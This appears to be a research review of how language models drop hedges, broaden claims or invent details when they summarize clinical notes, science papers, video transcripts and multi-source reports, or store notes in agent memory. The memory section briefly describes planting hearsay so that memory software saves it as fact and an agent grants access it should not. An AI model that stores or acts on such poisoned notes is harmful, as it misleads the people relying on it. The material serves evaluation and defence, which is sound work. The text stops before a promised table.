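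One safeguard against changes in certainty is to have a second model check the rewrite. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026) tested this with four newer models and 80 short passages. Kaliutau made one change to each passage, such as "often" to "always" or "roughly" to "exactly", and asked the models whether the new version preserved the meaning. Gemma 4 then reworded the rest of the passage while keeping the altered sentence word for word, and the models judged it again. In the final condition, they judged the same rewrites with a short checklist of changes to look for, including changes in certainty, frequency and scope. The table shows how many altered passages each model wrongly approved.

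| Checking model | Planted change only | Rest of passage reworded | Reworded, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |

The checkers sometimes approved a rewrite even when their output mentioned the change. DeepSeek passed one rewrite while describing a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", but rejected the same text when given the checklist. The rewrites were also less faithful than Kaliutau intended. Gemma's instructions were to keep every claim and qualification, but 20 of the 24 rewrites chosen for review showed a possible change in meaning beyond the planted one.

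The checklist may make a checker reject good rewrites. Kaliutau's experiment could not measure how often this happens, because it included no complete paraphrases known to be faithful. At least one checker, GLM, became too strict with the list, rejecting 8 of 77 passages in which only the heading had changed.

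## What happens to diagnostic uncertainty when medical text is summarized?

Language models that summarize clinical notes or rewrite them for patients often turn a tentative diagnosis into a firm one. The rate is unclear because the two largest tests used different methods and got very different results. The evidence here concerns doubt that clinicians, researchers or video makers expressed in a source text, not a model's doubt about its own answers.

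### Why "possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" lead to different care

Doctors may treat a definite pneumonia at once, but "possible pneumonia" also gives them reason to order more imaging, treat other conditions that could explain the symptoms, and reconsider the diagnosis if the patient doesn't improve. The doubt is often justified. CIDRAP's *VA study finds diagnostic uncertainty is common with pneumonia* (2024) describes an analysis of 2.4 million admissions to US veterans' hospitals. Among patients first diagnosed with pneumonia, 36% no longer had that diagnosis at discharge. Emergency doctors expressed uncertainty in 58% of their notes, and 10% of patients received antibiotics, corticosteroids and diuretics within a day, a sign that doctors were treating several possible conditions at once.

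The wording of a radiology report can also affect what other doctors do. *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions* cites a finding that the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% for reports with the wording "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% for those with "benign cyst".

In the United States, a hedge can determine whether a disease goes on a patient's record. Under the CDC's *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting FY 2027*, clinics must not assign a disease code to a "probable" or "suspected" diagnosis, and record the symptoms or test results instead. If a summarizer dropped "probable" from a clinic note before coding, the patient could wrongly be given the disease code. For inpatients, however, hospitals code a diagnosis that is still "possible" at discharge as if it were established,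 so anyone who later sees only the code can't tell that the doctor was unsure. The reason given for this rule is that the tests and initial treatment are much the same for a suspected diagnosis as for an established one. The hedge may therefore matter more for what happens afterwards.

*The rules of actionable reporting* distinguishes appropriate expressions of uncertainty from evasive ones that radiologists use to avoid committing themselves. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, the more certain a scan report sounded, the more likely the patient was to have appendicitis, so the wording carried information. But 15.5% of the reports were indeterminate, and reassessing their wording without looking at the scans again reduced that to 12.0%. A summarizer that has only the report can't check whether the scan justifies the report's uncertainty.

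### What three models did to 9,184 clinical statements

Du and colleagues took 200 documents of each of six types, including radiology findings, discharge diagnoses and pathology reports. From these 1,200 documents they extracted 9,184 cue-target pairs, covering the five levels of doubt described earlier.

Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, then did two tasks. One was a brief handoff summary for the next clinician, and the other was a plain-language version for the patient. The main measures are:

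- **Retention rate:** the share of all source pairs whose target appears in the new text.
- **Preservation rate:** the share of retained pairs that keep their original level of doubt.
- **Certainty-assertion rate:** the share of retained pairs that lose their cue and become definite statements.
- **Over-hedging rate:** the share of retained pairs that move away from certainty.

The table gives the results under the plain prompts, which didn't mention uncertainty. The last column, the product of the first two rates, is the share of the original pairs that survived with their level of doubt intact.

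| Model and task | Retention | Preservation | Certainty assertion | Over-hedging | Joint survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, summary | 55.3% | 43.3% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 23.9% |
| Claude, patient version | 32.8% | 33.6% | 45.0% | 1.3% | 11.0% |
| Gemini, summary | 50.0% | 45.6% | 38.1% | 2.2% | 22.8% |
| Gemini, patient version | 46.5% | 39.0% | 42.7% | 1.5% | 18.1% |
| gpt-oss, summary | 53.4% | 44.4% | 37.9% | 1.8% | 23.7% |
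| gpt-oss, patient version | 48.1% | 37.8% | 42.8% | 2.0% | 18.2% |

For Claude's summaries, the joint survival rate is

0.5525 × 0.4332 ≈ 0.24

About 45 of every 100 pairs in the source notes disappeared, 24 kept their level of doubt, and 23 became definite statements. Another 4 moved partway up or down the scale, and the remaining 4 don't fit any of the published categories.

The preservation rate, which excludes dropped targets, is the relevant one for a clinician who has only the summary. The joint rate matters to someone deciding whether the summary can replace the original note, but it counts every omission as a failure, even though a brief handoff is supposed to leave things out.

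The two kinds of rate can also rank texts differently. Of the pairs Claude retained, it turned a larger share into definite statements in its patient versions (45.0%) than in its summaries (41.9%). But the patient versions look safer when all source pairs are counted, with about 15 of every 100 becoming definite compared with 23 in the summaries, simply because they omit more pairs.

The plain prompt for patient versions included an instruction to rewrite the text "without changing its meaning", but models still made many hedged statements definite. A more explicit instruction to preserve hedges helped but did not solve the problem.

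### How far to trust these rates

The preservation rate includes firm denials as well as hedges. Firm denials make up 3,233 of the pairs (35%), and the rest are probable (2,147), possible (2,631), indeterminate (467) or under investigation (706). Du and colleagues don't break down the rewriting results by level, so the preservation rate for hedges alone is unknown.

If denials also made up 35% of the pairs retained in Claude's summaries, and the overall preservation rate was 43%, Claude could have preserved anywhere from about 13% to about 67% of the hedges. The share would be lowest if Claude preserved every denial and highest if it preserved none.

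The scoring may have missed reworded denials, as it may have missed reworded hedges. "You do not have pneumonia" is a natural sentence in a patient version but contains none of the listed denial cues, so a program that looked only for those cues would count it as a definite statement that the patient has pneumonia. Models would probably preserve denials well, since actually turning "no pneumonia" into "pneumonia" would be a glaring error.

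The retention rates have a similar weakness. If a patient version describes a pulmonary embolism as "a clot that has travelled to your lung" and the program doesn't recognize the description, it will count the claim as lost. The measured rates are therefore probably too low, especially for patient versions.

The low over-hedging rates need caution for a different reason. Every pair in the benchmark starts with a cue, so the benchmark contains no plain positive diagnoses such as "the patient has pneumonia" and would not catch a model that changed these to "possible pneumonia". The results show that models rarely made an already hedged diagnosis more doubtful, but not how often they add doubt to a firm one.

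The source labels come from fixed rules that assign each phrase one level of doubt. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) reports that radiologists vary widely in how they interpret hedging phrases, so some readers may see no difference between "probable" and "possible". This matters less for the certainty-assertion rate, which counts cues that vanished altogether. Du and colleagues also favoured documents with many levels of doubt, so the rates don't describe a typical hospital note.

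### Altering the report to see whether the summary changes

Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, changed terms in the conclusions of scan reports and checked whether the patient summaries changed accordingly. In one example, they replaced "no evidence" of gallbladder inflammation with "cannot exclude", and the new summary correctly used the phrase "cannot be ruled out".

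Six models summarized the original and altered versions of 300 reports. GPT-5 then judged whether each summary of an altered report kept the right level of diagnostic certainty. The best model, GPT-5-mini, passed about 85% of the time.

In a separate analysis, the judge listed the differences between the two summaries of each report, and a program checked whether the list included the planted changes. The table shows how often the list left them out.

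| Type of term changed | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, such as "cannot exclude" | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Descriptors, such as "substantial" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Pathology, such as "embolus" | 8.1% | 11.7% |

The models missed changes in confidence much more often than changes of disease, but about as often as changes in anatomical detail or severity. Of the terms singled out, "suspicious", which the study classes as a descriptor, had the highest miss rates. The two models missed 52% and 59% of the changes to it, though there were only 46. These rates don't measure only lost hedges, because a change would also count as missed if both summaries omitted the finding or the judge overlooked the difference.

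Two trainee radiologists rated 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries, but their ratings do little to confirm the 85% figure. Their agreement on whether a summary maintained certainty had a macro F1 score of 0.50. This score averages agreement on the "yes" and "no" answers, and two people answering at random, with the same proportion of yeses, would also score about 0.50. GPT-5's agreement with the two radiologists was barely higher, at 0.54 and 0.52. Paschali and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the task's subjectivity.

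In the same study, 12 of 100 additions that models made without support in the reports were qualifiers about confidence. This suggests that models sometimes invent such wording as well as remove it. The study doesn't specify whether these qualifiers made the text sound more or less certain.

The 85% pass rate is far higher than the preservation rates of 34% to 46%, and several differences between the benchmarks may explain the gap. They tested different models, and Paschali and colleagues used short conclusions with about three to five numbered points, whereas the documents in the other benchmark averaged 572 words. Scoring probably matters too, because the judge could accept an equivalent paraphrase that fixed rules might reject. But the judge gave one verdict for a whole summary, which should make passing harder. Belem and colleagues found that 12.5% to 38.3% of single radiology sentences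 changed in certainty, which is closer to the 85% pass rate.

### Grades of evidence in summaries for the public

In medical research, deleting one word can change the stated quality of the evidence. GRADE, a widely used system for rating evidence, links each grade to standard wording. *Efficacy and Safety of Cannabis Derivates and Their Synthetic Analogs* gives these examples:

| Certainty of evidence | Wording |
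|---|---|
| High | The treatment "reduces" the risk |
| Moderate | It "probably reduces" the risk |
| Low | It "may reduce" the risk |
| Very low | Its effects are "very uncertain" |

A summarizer that deletes "probably" therefore raises the evidence by one grade, and one that changes "may reduce" to "reduces" raises it by two.

Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, uses similar phrases in its summaries for the public. Two studies of ChatGPT's versions of these summaries had more encouraging results than the studies of clinical notes.

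In *Using ChatGPT to Improve the Presentation of Plain Language Summaries*, Šuto Pavičić, Marušić and Buljan (2025) had ChatGPT-4 write three plain-language versions of each of 275 abstracts about cancer treatments. They classified each conclusion as conclusive, inconclusive or unclear, and found no difference in category between the abstracts and any of the versions.

These categories are too broad to detect many changes in grade. Moderate-quality and high-quality evidence both count as conclusive, so a summary could change "probably reduces" to "reduces" and stay in the same category. ChatGPT's summaries also showed some sign of a firmer tone. A word-based score for confident, authoritative language had a median of 50 in the human-written summaries and between 67 and 80 in ChatGPT's.

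*ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025) reports a blinded trial with 18 reviews. Two members of a Cochrane editorial group, who were also co-authors of the study, checked each human and ChatGPT summary against Cochrane's guidance. They judged that the summary sufficiently described the limitations of the evidence in 23 of 36 assessments (64%) for ChatGPT and 13 of 36 (36%) for the human writers.

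The prompt probably explains much of ChatGPT's advantage. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues based it on Cochrane's guidance and revised it after early versions led ChatGPT to omit content or alter its meaning. The trial therefore shows that a model with careful instructions can outperform authors who often don't follow the same guidance. The checklist covered whether a summary described limitations, but not whether its wording matched the grade of each finding. ChatGPT still fell short in more than a third of assessments.

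### Summaries of medical videos

Losing hedges could also make misinformation harder to detect. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) tested a Japanese language model on 74 long YouTube videos. One of the researchers had labelled 10 of the videos "real" and 64 "fake", meaning false or misleading in a way that could harm viewers' health. The model classified each video from its title, its description and one of four versions of its transcript.

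| Version of the transcript | Fake videos judged real (of 64) | Real videos judged fake (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1 | 6 |
| Summary by a small model, Qwen2 7B | 32 | 2 |
| Retrieved passages | 14 | 3 |
| Extracted medical sentences | 9 | 4 |

Conversational hedges, such as "maybe" and "I wonder", were much less frequent in the summaries than in the full transcripts. Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that", became slightly more common, but not enough to make up for the loss. In a separate count using a standard word list, both tentative words and words expressing certainty became less frequent, so the summaries weren't simply more assertive. Some of the lost hedges may have been verbal filler, since the hedges counted included a Japanese expression for "kind of".

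Wake and colleagues conclude that increased certainty alone can't explain the errors. They suggest that summaries make fake videos seem more coherent and authoritative by removing emotional and conversational language and emphasizing technical and institutional terms. The results for extracted sentences support this conclusion, since the number of fake videos that passed as real rose from one to nine even though the rate of hedges didn't change significantly. In a check of eight videos, the extraction had missed 77% of the medically relevant sentences.

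The summaries may also have made the model more inclined to answer "real" in general. With full transcripts, it called 69 of the 74 videos fake, including most of the real ones. The average of its success rates on real and fake videos, weighted equally, is 69% for full transcripts, 65% for summaries, 74% for retrieved passages and 73% for extracted sentences. These averages don't establish which version is best, because there were only ten real videos and a different answer on one of them would move an average by five points. But they suggest that the jump from 1 to 32 missed fakes overstates the decline in the model's ability to tell real videos from fake ones. To isolate the effect of the hedges, researchers would need to restore them to the summaries, leave everything else unchanged and rerun the classifier.

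## Do summaries of research state findings more firmly than the sources do?

Language models often state research findings more broadly than the papers they summarize. When they combine many papers into one report, they also tend to draw firmer conclusions than the evidence supports. It is less clear how often they delete a hedge from a finding, because the largest studies count other changes. These studies all concern limits and doubt expressed in source texts, not a model's doubt about its own answers.

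### How often people overstate research

People who summarize research for the public overstate it too. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories. For studies that had found only a correlation, they rated each main claim on a seven-level scale, from no claim, through "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" and "might increase cancer risk", to "increases cancer risk".

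A press release counted as exaggerated if its headline or first two sentences made a stronger claim than any in the paper's abstract or discussion, and 33% did. Among press releases involving advice, 40% gave more direct advice than the paper. Among those about animals, cells or simulations, 36% implied more about humans than the paper did. News stories mostly followed the press release, exaggerating the causal claim 81% of the time when the press release had done so and 18% when it hadn't.

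On this scale, "might increase" ranks above "is associated with", so a press officer can add a hedge and still exaggerate by turning a correlation into a possible cause. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the earlier study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. They point out that readers don't consistently notice the difference between such phrases. Not counting these small steps as exaggeration lowers the exaggeration rate, but exaggeration in news is still linked to exaggeration in press releases. In the replication, 27% of press releases overstated a causal claim.

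*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) is the closest human comparison for caveats. The researchers added 534 press releases from scientific journals to the earlier collection and looked for caveats, such as a warning that a study could not establish cause. Only 14% of the relevant press releases had one. Even when a press release had a caveat, only 46% of the news stories included one, compared with 10% when it didn't.

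Adding caution to a press release doesn't seem to reduce its news coverage. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial with 312 press releases. The researchers suggested more cautious claims for some press releases, and for some they suggested a sentence on whether the study could establish cause. Press releases assigned either kind of suggestion got about as much news coverage as the rest. Statements on whether the study could establish cause appeared in 15% of the news stories in the groups assigned one and 10% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The test was weak because press officers could refuse the suggestions and some press releases already contained such a statement.

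### Broader claims in models' summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, had ten models write 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of them from abstracts and 600 from full articles. They classed a text as having a generalized conclusion if it contained at least one of the following:

- a generic, which makes a claim about a whole category without saying how much of it the claim covers, as in "parental warmth is protective"
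- a result in the present tense, such as "the drug lowers blood pressure" rather than "lowered"
- a recommendation, such as that doctors should offer a therapy

Two researchers coded the texts. A third, who didn't know where the texts came from, coded 100 of them and agreed closely with the first two (a kappa of 0.79 to 0.95).

In general science journals such as *Nature*, 88 out of 100 original abstracts already had generalized conclusions, which left little room for an increase. Only 20 out of 100 did in medical journals. The table shows the results for the medical abstracts when the prompt simply asked for a summary.

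| Text | Share with a generalized conclusion |
|---|---|
| Original medical abstracts | 20% |
| Claude 2 | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% |

An instruction to avoid inaccuracies raised the rate further in most of the models tested with it. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between any Claude model's summaries and the abstracts, and recommend Claude for summarizing science. That assessment is too favorable to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which introduced a generalized conclusion in 22 summaries and removed one in only 2, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

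The study also compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the ratio of probabilities is smaller. If 30% of the experts' summaries had generalized conclusions, for example, about 68% of the models' would, a little over twice the rate. The combined figure also covers models that differed widely. The published coefficients imply an odds ratio of about 2 for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

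Utrecht University's press release on Peters and Chin-Yee's study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, stated the findings more firmly than the study did. According to the release, models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. Peters and Chin-Yee had judged only whether the conclusions were broader than the original, not whether they were accurate, and the 73% comes from one model with one prompt.

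### Lost scope and lost hedges

These rates are weak evidence of hedge loss. Changing "the treatment may reduce pain" to "the treatment reduces pain" deletes a hedge, but the coding would not count the change because both versions are present-tense generics. A summary can also gain a hedge and still count as an overgeneralization. One abstract reported that, among patients having a hip or knee replaced, aspirin "resulted in" more blood clots than enoxaparin, another anti-clotting drug. In Llama 3.3's summary, the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as an overgeneralization, although "suggests" sounds less certain than "resulted in". They note that the broadened claims often contained hedges. Belem and colleagues, who compared certainty directly, found that models made some single findings sound more certain and others less.

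In practice the overall measure depends heavily on tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations usually are too. In the detailed results for the four older models, the number of summaries counted as overgeneralizing equals the number that changed from past to present tense in all eight combinations of model and prompt.

Kolagar and Zarcone had earlier come closer to measuring whether summaries keep expressions of doubt. For each such expression in GPT-4's summaries, they found the most similar passage in the source article and checked whether it contained an expression of the same kind. About two-thirds did (426 of 632). Those 426 corresponded to 865 expressions in the articles, a recall of 49%. The summaries didn't lose all of the other half, since one "may" in a summary can cover two in the source.

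Conditions such as "if it rains" had the lowest match rate. Only 12 of the 35 in the summaries (34%) had a counterpart in the matching passage, compared with 68% of expressions like "may". Thirty-five conditions are too few to establish a pattern, though the result fits the evidence that models handle scope poorly. The matching was strict, because a passage containing several kinds of expression counted as a mismatch. The articles came from an education news site and a self-help blog, so the results may not hold for research papers.

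### Is it a difference of genre?

Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that Peters and Chin-Yee may have measured a difference between kinds of writing. An abstract in a leading medical journal is unusually restrained, whereas readers expect a summary to explain what a finding means. A summary's departures from the abstract's wording then look like errors, even where they are reasonable inferences.

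The scoring of tense supports this criticism. Leading medical journals prefer to report results in the past tense, and a model that doesn't follow this convention will score badly. In one listed example, an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated with" fewer cancers among adults with obesity. DeepSeek wrote that the study had concluded that surgery "is associated with" fewer cancers in the same group, a change that would leave few readers with a different belief.

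However, genre can't explain everything, because the models' rates ranged from 19% to 89% on the same medical abstracts with the same request. A summary therefore doesn't have to broaden its source. The *Journal Watch* summaries weren't significantly more general than the articles, although their editors may favour the past tense. Some of the changes clearly altered the meaning. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at two specified weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, omitting the doses, the comparison and the time limit and adding a claim about safety. The study doesn't separate such changes from harmless shifts of tense, so the share of summaries that would mislead a reader is unknown.

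Models may also be poor at judging which generalizations are harmless. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated scientific conclusions, including generics, more highly than lay readers or experts did. That could lead them to write summaries that the researchers would find too broad.

Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, found signs that abstracts state findings more firmly than discussion sections, contrary to Grawitch's assumption. Thelwall had gpt-oss-120b rate how strongly about 14,000 articles from eight journals stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion. In the other two, which covered the humanities and the social sciences, the sections differed little.

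The two positions are partly compatible, since a discussion can range more widely than the abstract while stating the main result more cautiously. But Thelwall's finding means that a summary can match the abstract exactly and still overstate the paper. Its δ would be zero against the abstract but positive against the discussion. This matters because paywalls often leave models with only the abstract. The evidence is preliminary. One model rated all three sections in a single reply, nobody checked its ratings against human ones, and Thelwall didn't test any summaries.

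It is also unclear how current models would do on the original test, since the ten models tested all date from March 2025 or earlier. In a check on only one article, Peters and Chin-Yee's own, Grawitch tried the three prompts with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and didn't reliably see the same generalizations.

### Reports that combine many sources

Newer systems search the web, read multiple documents and write a report with citations. Such a report can mislead even if each sentence has a source, because other sources the system found may contradict it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call a claim smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and has some support, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. They measure smoothing in four steps.

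1. A model extracts the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, with their hedges and scope limits.
2. For each conclusion, one agent searches every cited document for supporting evidence, and another searches for anything that contradicts or qualifies it.
3. A model groups the evidence by topic, so that findings on the same point sit together.
4. An LLM judge, GPT-5, decides how much the conclusion would have to change to fit the evidence and gives it a score from 1 to 5.

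A score of 1 means the conclusion needs no change, and 2 means it needs a caveat. A 3 means it lacks an important qualification, a 4 means it needs to be narrowed substantially or to present the evidence as mixed, and a 5 means it needs to be replaced.

Singha Roy and colleagues applied this to seven systems, using 125 questions from four datasets. The first two columns of figures give the lowest and highest results across the datasets. The last column gives the median report length on ResearcherBench, the largest dataset.

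| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more | Scoring 4 or 5 | Words per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% | 1–3% | 1,710 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% | 2–4% | 1,828 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% | 3–9% | 1,328 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% | 5–9% | 2,125 |
| DR Tulu (open) | 59–69% | 7–13% | 1,948 |
| QUEST (open) | 55–73% | 12–23% | 1,332 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% | 4,860 |

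Every system left an important qualification out of at least 22% of its main conclusions on every dataset. Some of these conclusions used boosters such as "definitively proves". Others extended a result beyond the conditions of the experiment, or combined findings that nobody had tested together. One report, for example, stated that three techniques for making models more efficient would together keep a very large model fast, although the sources had examined each technique separately. Questions about which of two approaches was more promising also seemed to encourage these omissions, since they push a system to choose one.

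Longer reports were hedged no better than shorter ones. Gemini's reports were more than twice as long as any other system's on ResearcherBench and had the worst scores. Within each system, longer reports scored slightly worse on average, with a correlation of 0.12. Gemini also cited far more documents, which gave the sceptical agent more chances to find objections. That probably isn't the main reason for its scores, because the number of citations had almost no relation to smoothing within a system.

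### How much the judge's scores can support

Two of the paper's authors scored 73 conclusions by hand without knowing which system had written them. GPT-5 gave exactly the same score as the first author 56% of the time and was within one point 93% of the time, which is about as closely as the two authors agreed with each other. (The paper reports GPT-5's alpha as 0.62 in one place and 0.68 in another.) But of the conclusions that GPT-5 scored 3 or more, the first author scored only 62% that high, so many of the conclusions counted as lacking an important qualification are open to dispute.

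The absolute figures also depend heavily on the judge. On the same conclusions, Luna averaged 1.71 with GPT-5 as the judge, 2.33 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.88 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.96 with the first author. All four ranked Luna as smoothing least, DR Tulu more and Gemini Deep Research most. Favouritism by an OpenAI judge can't explain this order, since Google's own model also rated Google's system as smoothing most. It may still affect the size of the gaps, because Luna and Gemini Deep Research were 1.33 points apart with GPT-5 as the judge and only 0.75 apart with the first author. The ranking of these three systems is better supported than any particular percentage.

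The extraction step also introduces bias. Its instructions are to keep hedges but remove phrases such as "according to", so a finding that the report attributed to one study reaches the judge as a plain assertion. Caveats count only if they appear close to the conclusion. This is a fair test for someone who reads only the main conclusions, but it understates how much doubt the whole report expresses.

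### Citing without reading

Smoothing may occur partly because the systems rarely open the documents they cite. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of them and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, Luna relied on search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, shorter than many abstracts. If authors put their qualifications mainly in the discussion section, as Thelwall's results suggest, these excerpts will seldom include them.

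Singha Roy and colleagues tested this by giving both models the full text of the documents they had cited, with and without an instruction to match their claims to the evidence. The table shows the share of conclusions scoring 3 or more.

| Condition | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report from web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with the instruction | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
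| Full documents with the instruction | 12% | 25% |

The combination worked much better than either change alone, presumably because a model can't report a qualification that is missing from its input and may leave out one that is there unless asked to include it. The changes to the conclusions went beyond adding hedges. In one report on how a model can keep old knowledge while learning new tasks, the original advice was to protect important parts of the network softly and never freeze them permanently, although the cited papers included evidence that freezing worked. The revised version recommended protecting those parts and listed freezing as one way to do it, without adding the word "may". Its score improved from 4 to 1.

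## What happens when AI agents store information or pass it on?

AI agents can turn a rumour into a plain statement of fact when they save it to memory. They can also drop uncertainty when they pass on a choice in a compact form, such as a search query or a data field. The memory experiments concern uncertainty in what a user told the agent, while the work on passing information between steps mostly concerns the model's own uncertainty, which may never have been put into words.

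### From a remark to a stored fact

Rereading every past conversation would be slow and expensive, so memory software keeps short notes instead. It typically works like this:

1. The software sends new messages to a language model with an instruction to extract lasting facts. The default prompt in *Manufactured Confidence* asks for "short standalone statements" that a later agent can rely on.
2. It converts each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the two together.
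3. When a new task arrives, it finds the statements closest in meaning and adds them to the agent's prompt.

In *FACTWASH*, Kwon gave one such product, mem0, the remark "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access after the reorg." The product recorded that Alice "was promoted to admin around late July or early August 2026" and now had access. It dropped the hedge and added a date that was not in the remark.

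The hedge disappears in the first step, when the model rewrites the remark. *Manufactured Confidence* found that, in the second step, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the numbers for hedged claims from those for flat ones. This difference has little effect on the search in the third step. On a scale where 1 means identical, "Alice is probably an admin" had a similarity of 0.91 to the flat claim, about the same as a confident paraphrase (0.90). If the software had stored a hedged note, a search would therefore find it about as easily as a flat one.

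### How often notes lose their hedges

Kwon, an independent researcher, wrote both papers alone. Most of the experiments use small sets of invented scenarios. The main measurement in *FACTWASH* compares notes from conversations written to contain hearsay with notes from real email threads from the energy company Enron. Kwon marked the notes that would mislead a later reader, then recorded what was wrong with them.

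In the hearsay set, 11 of the 20 misleading notes (55%) had lost a hedge, a source, a negation or a scope limit. In the email set, only 2 of the 29 misleading notes (7%) had. The other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. For example, someone emailed Lynn and Steve to ask whether the logistics department could build a report, and according to the note, Lynn worked with Steve in logistics.

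These percentages are shares of the misleading notes, not of all notes. The 20 hearsay notes appear to come from the set of 44 in the judge test described earlier. If so, 25% of all the notes in that set had this kind of loss. For email the figure is 2 of 94, or about 2%, in a sample that deliberately included extra notes flagged by an automatic checker. The hearsay figure is an upper bound for ordinary conversation, because Kwon planted the hearsay. The labels are also noisy. Kwon was the only labeller, and only 28 of 40 email notes got the same label when relabelled.

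Dropping a hedge or source often does no harm. Only about a third of the email notes that the checker flagged were misleading. According to Kwon, most of the claims in these emails were undisputed, so readers lost little when the wording became firmer.

In a separate run, Kwon gave mem0 ten hearsay remarks. It stored a note for eight of them and nothing for the other two, which is claim loss. The checker flagged five of the eight notes, but with so few notes, the 95% interval for the flagged share runs from 31% to 86%. The checker also mistakenly flagged one of five notes from confident, properly sourced statements. A second check looked for added information in all 13 notes and found eight additions. In five, mem0 had changed a word like "yesterday" to a calendar date, and in two it had added a made-up time. In the last, it had changed "reportedly" to "user reports", which replaces a doubtful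 claim's hedge with a named source.

Scope limits are harder to check. If "Alice can access the test server" becomes "Alice has server access", the note describes a broader permission without sounding more certain. Kwon tried flagging every note that dropped a descriptive word like "test", but this rule also flagged 86 of 89 acceptable notes, because shortening a text nearly always removes such words.

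### Comparing memory products

*Manufactured Confidence* compares two products, mem0 and LangMem, with a control that saves every message word for word. Each received five casual remarks about Alice's promotion, such as "FYI Alice got bumped up to admin yesterday." Both products rewrote all five as plain facts, while the control rewrote none. Anyone who can add messages could exploit this by planting a false claim.

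The paper describes this as turning hedged remarks into confident facts, but none of the five remarks contains a hedge. The score measures whether a note states the claim without an attribution such as "said" or "user:". The control adds "user:" before every message, so it could not have failed. The result is good evidence that the two products drop attributions and make casual remarks sound more official, but weak evidence that they drop hedges.

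A smaller test of a third product, Zep, did use hedges. Zep stores facts as links between people and things, and revises them as new information arrives. For eleven of the twelve fictional people in the test, Zep dropped "rumor has it" and stored a flat statement that the person had become an administrator. It never turned "probably an admin" into a flat statement, which could mean that it kept the hedge or that it stored no claim. Zep also kept the original messages, so an agent could in principle look up the exact wording.

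### When a true remark goes out of date

A note can mislead even if the original remark was true. Another test in *Manufactured Confidence* used four invented conversations that mentioned early on that Alice was an administrator, then moved to other subjects. She had lost that status by the time an agent had to decide on her requests.

When the conversation mentioned the change, mem0 and LangMem both updated their notes, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened elsewhere, both kept the old fact in all four cases, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

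The paper's claim that the stored fact carries no trace of its age is not quite right for mem0, whose note dated the promotion to around June 19, 2026. LangMem's note was worse in this respect because it gave the date of Alice's promotion as "last week", which becomes false as the note ages. Neither product could have recorded a change that nobody mentioned to it, and a word-for-word record would have gone out of date too. The notes lacked a scope limit, such as "as of June 19".

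### Which hedges agents act on

A surviving hedge helps only if it changes what the next agent does. To test this, Kwon bypassed the memory software and put differently worded notes directly into an agent's prompt. All the notes contained the false claim that Alice was an administrator. The agent could grant a request, deny it or refer it to someone else. The table shows how often it granted access that Alice should not have had. The 81% in the first row is effectively the maximum, given the mix of requests.

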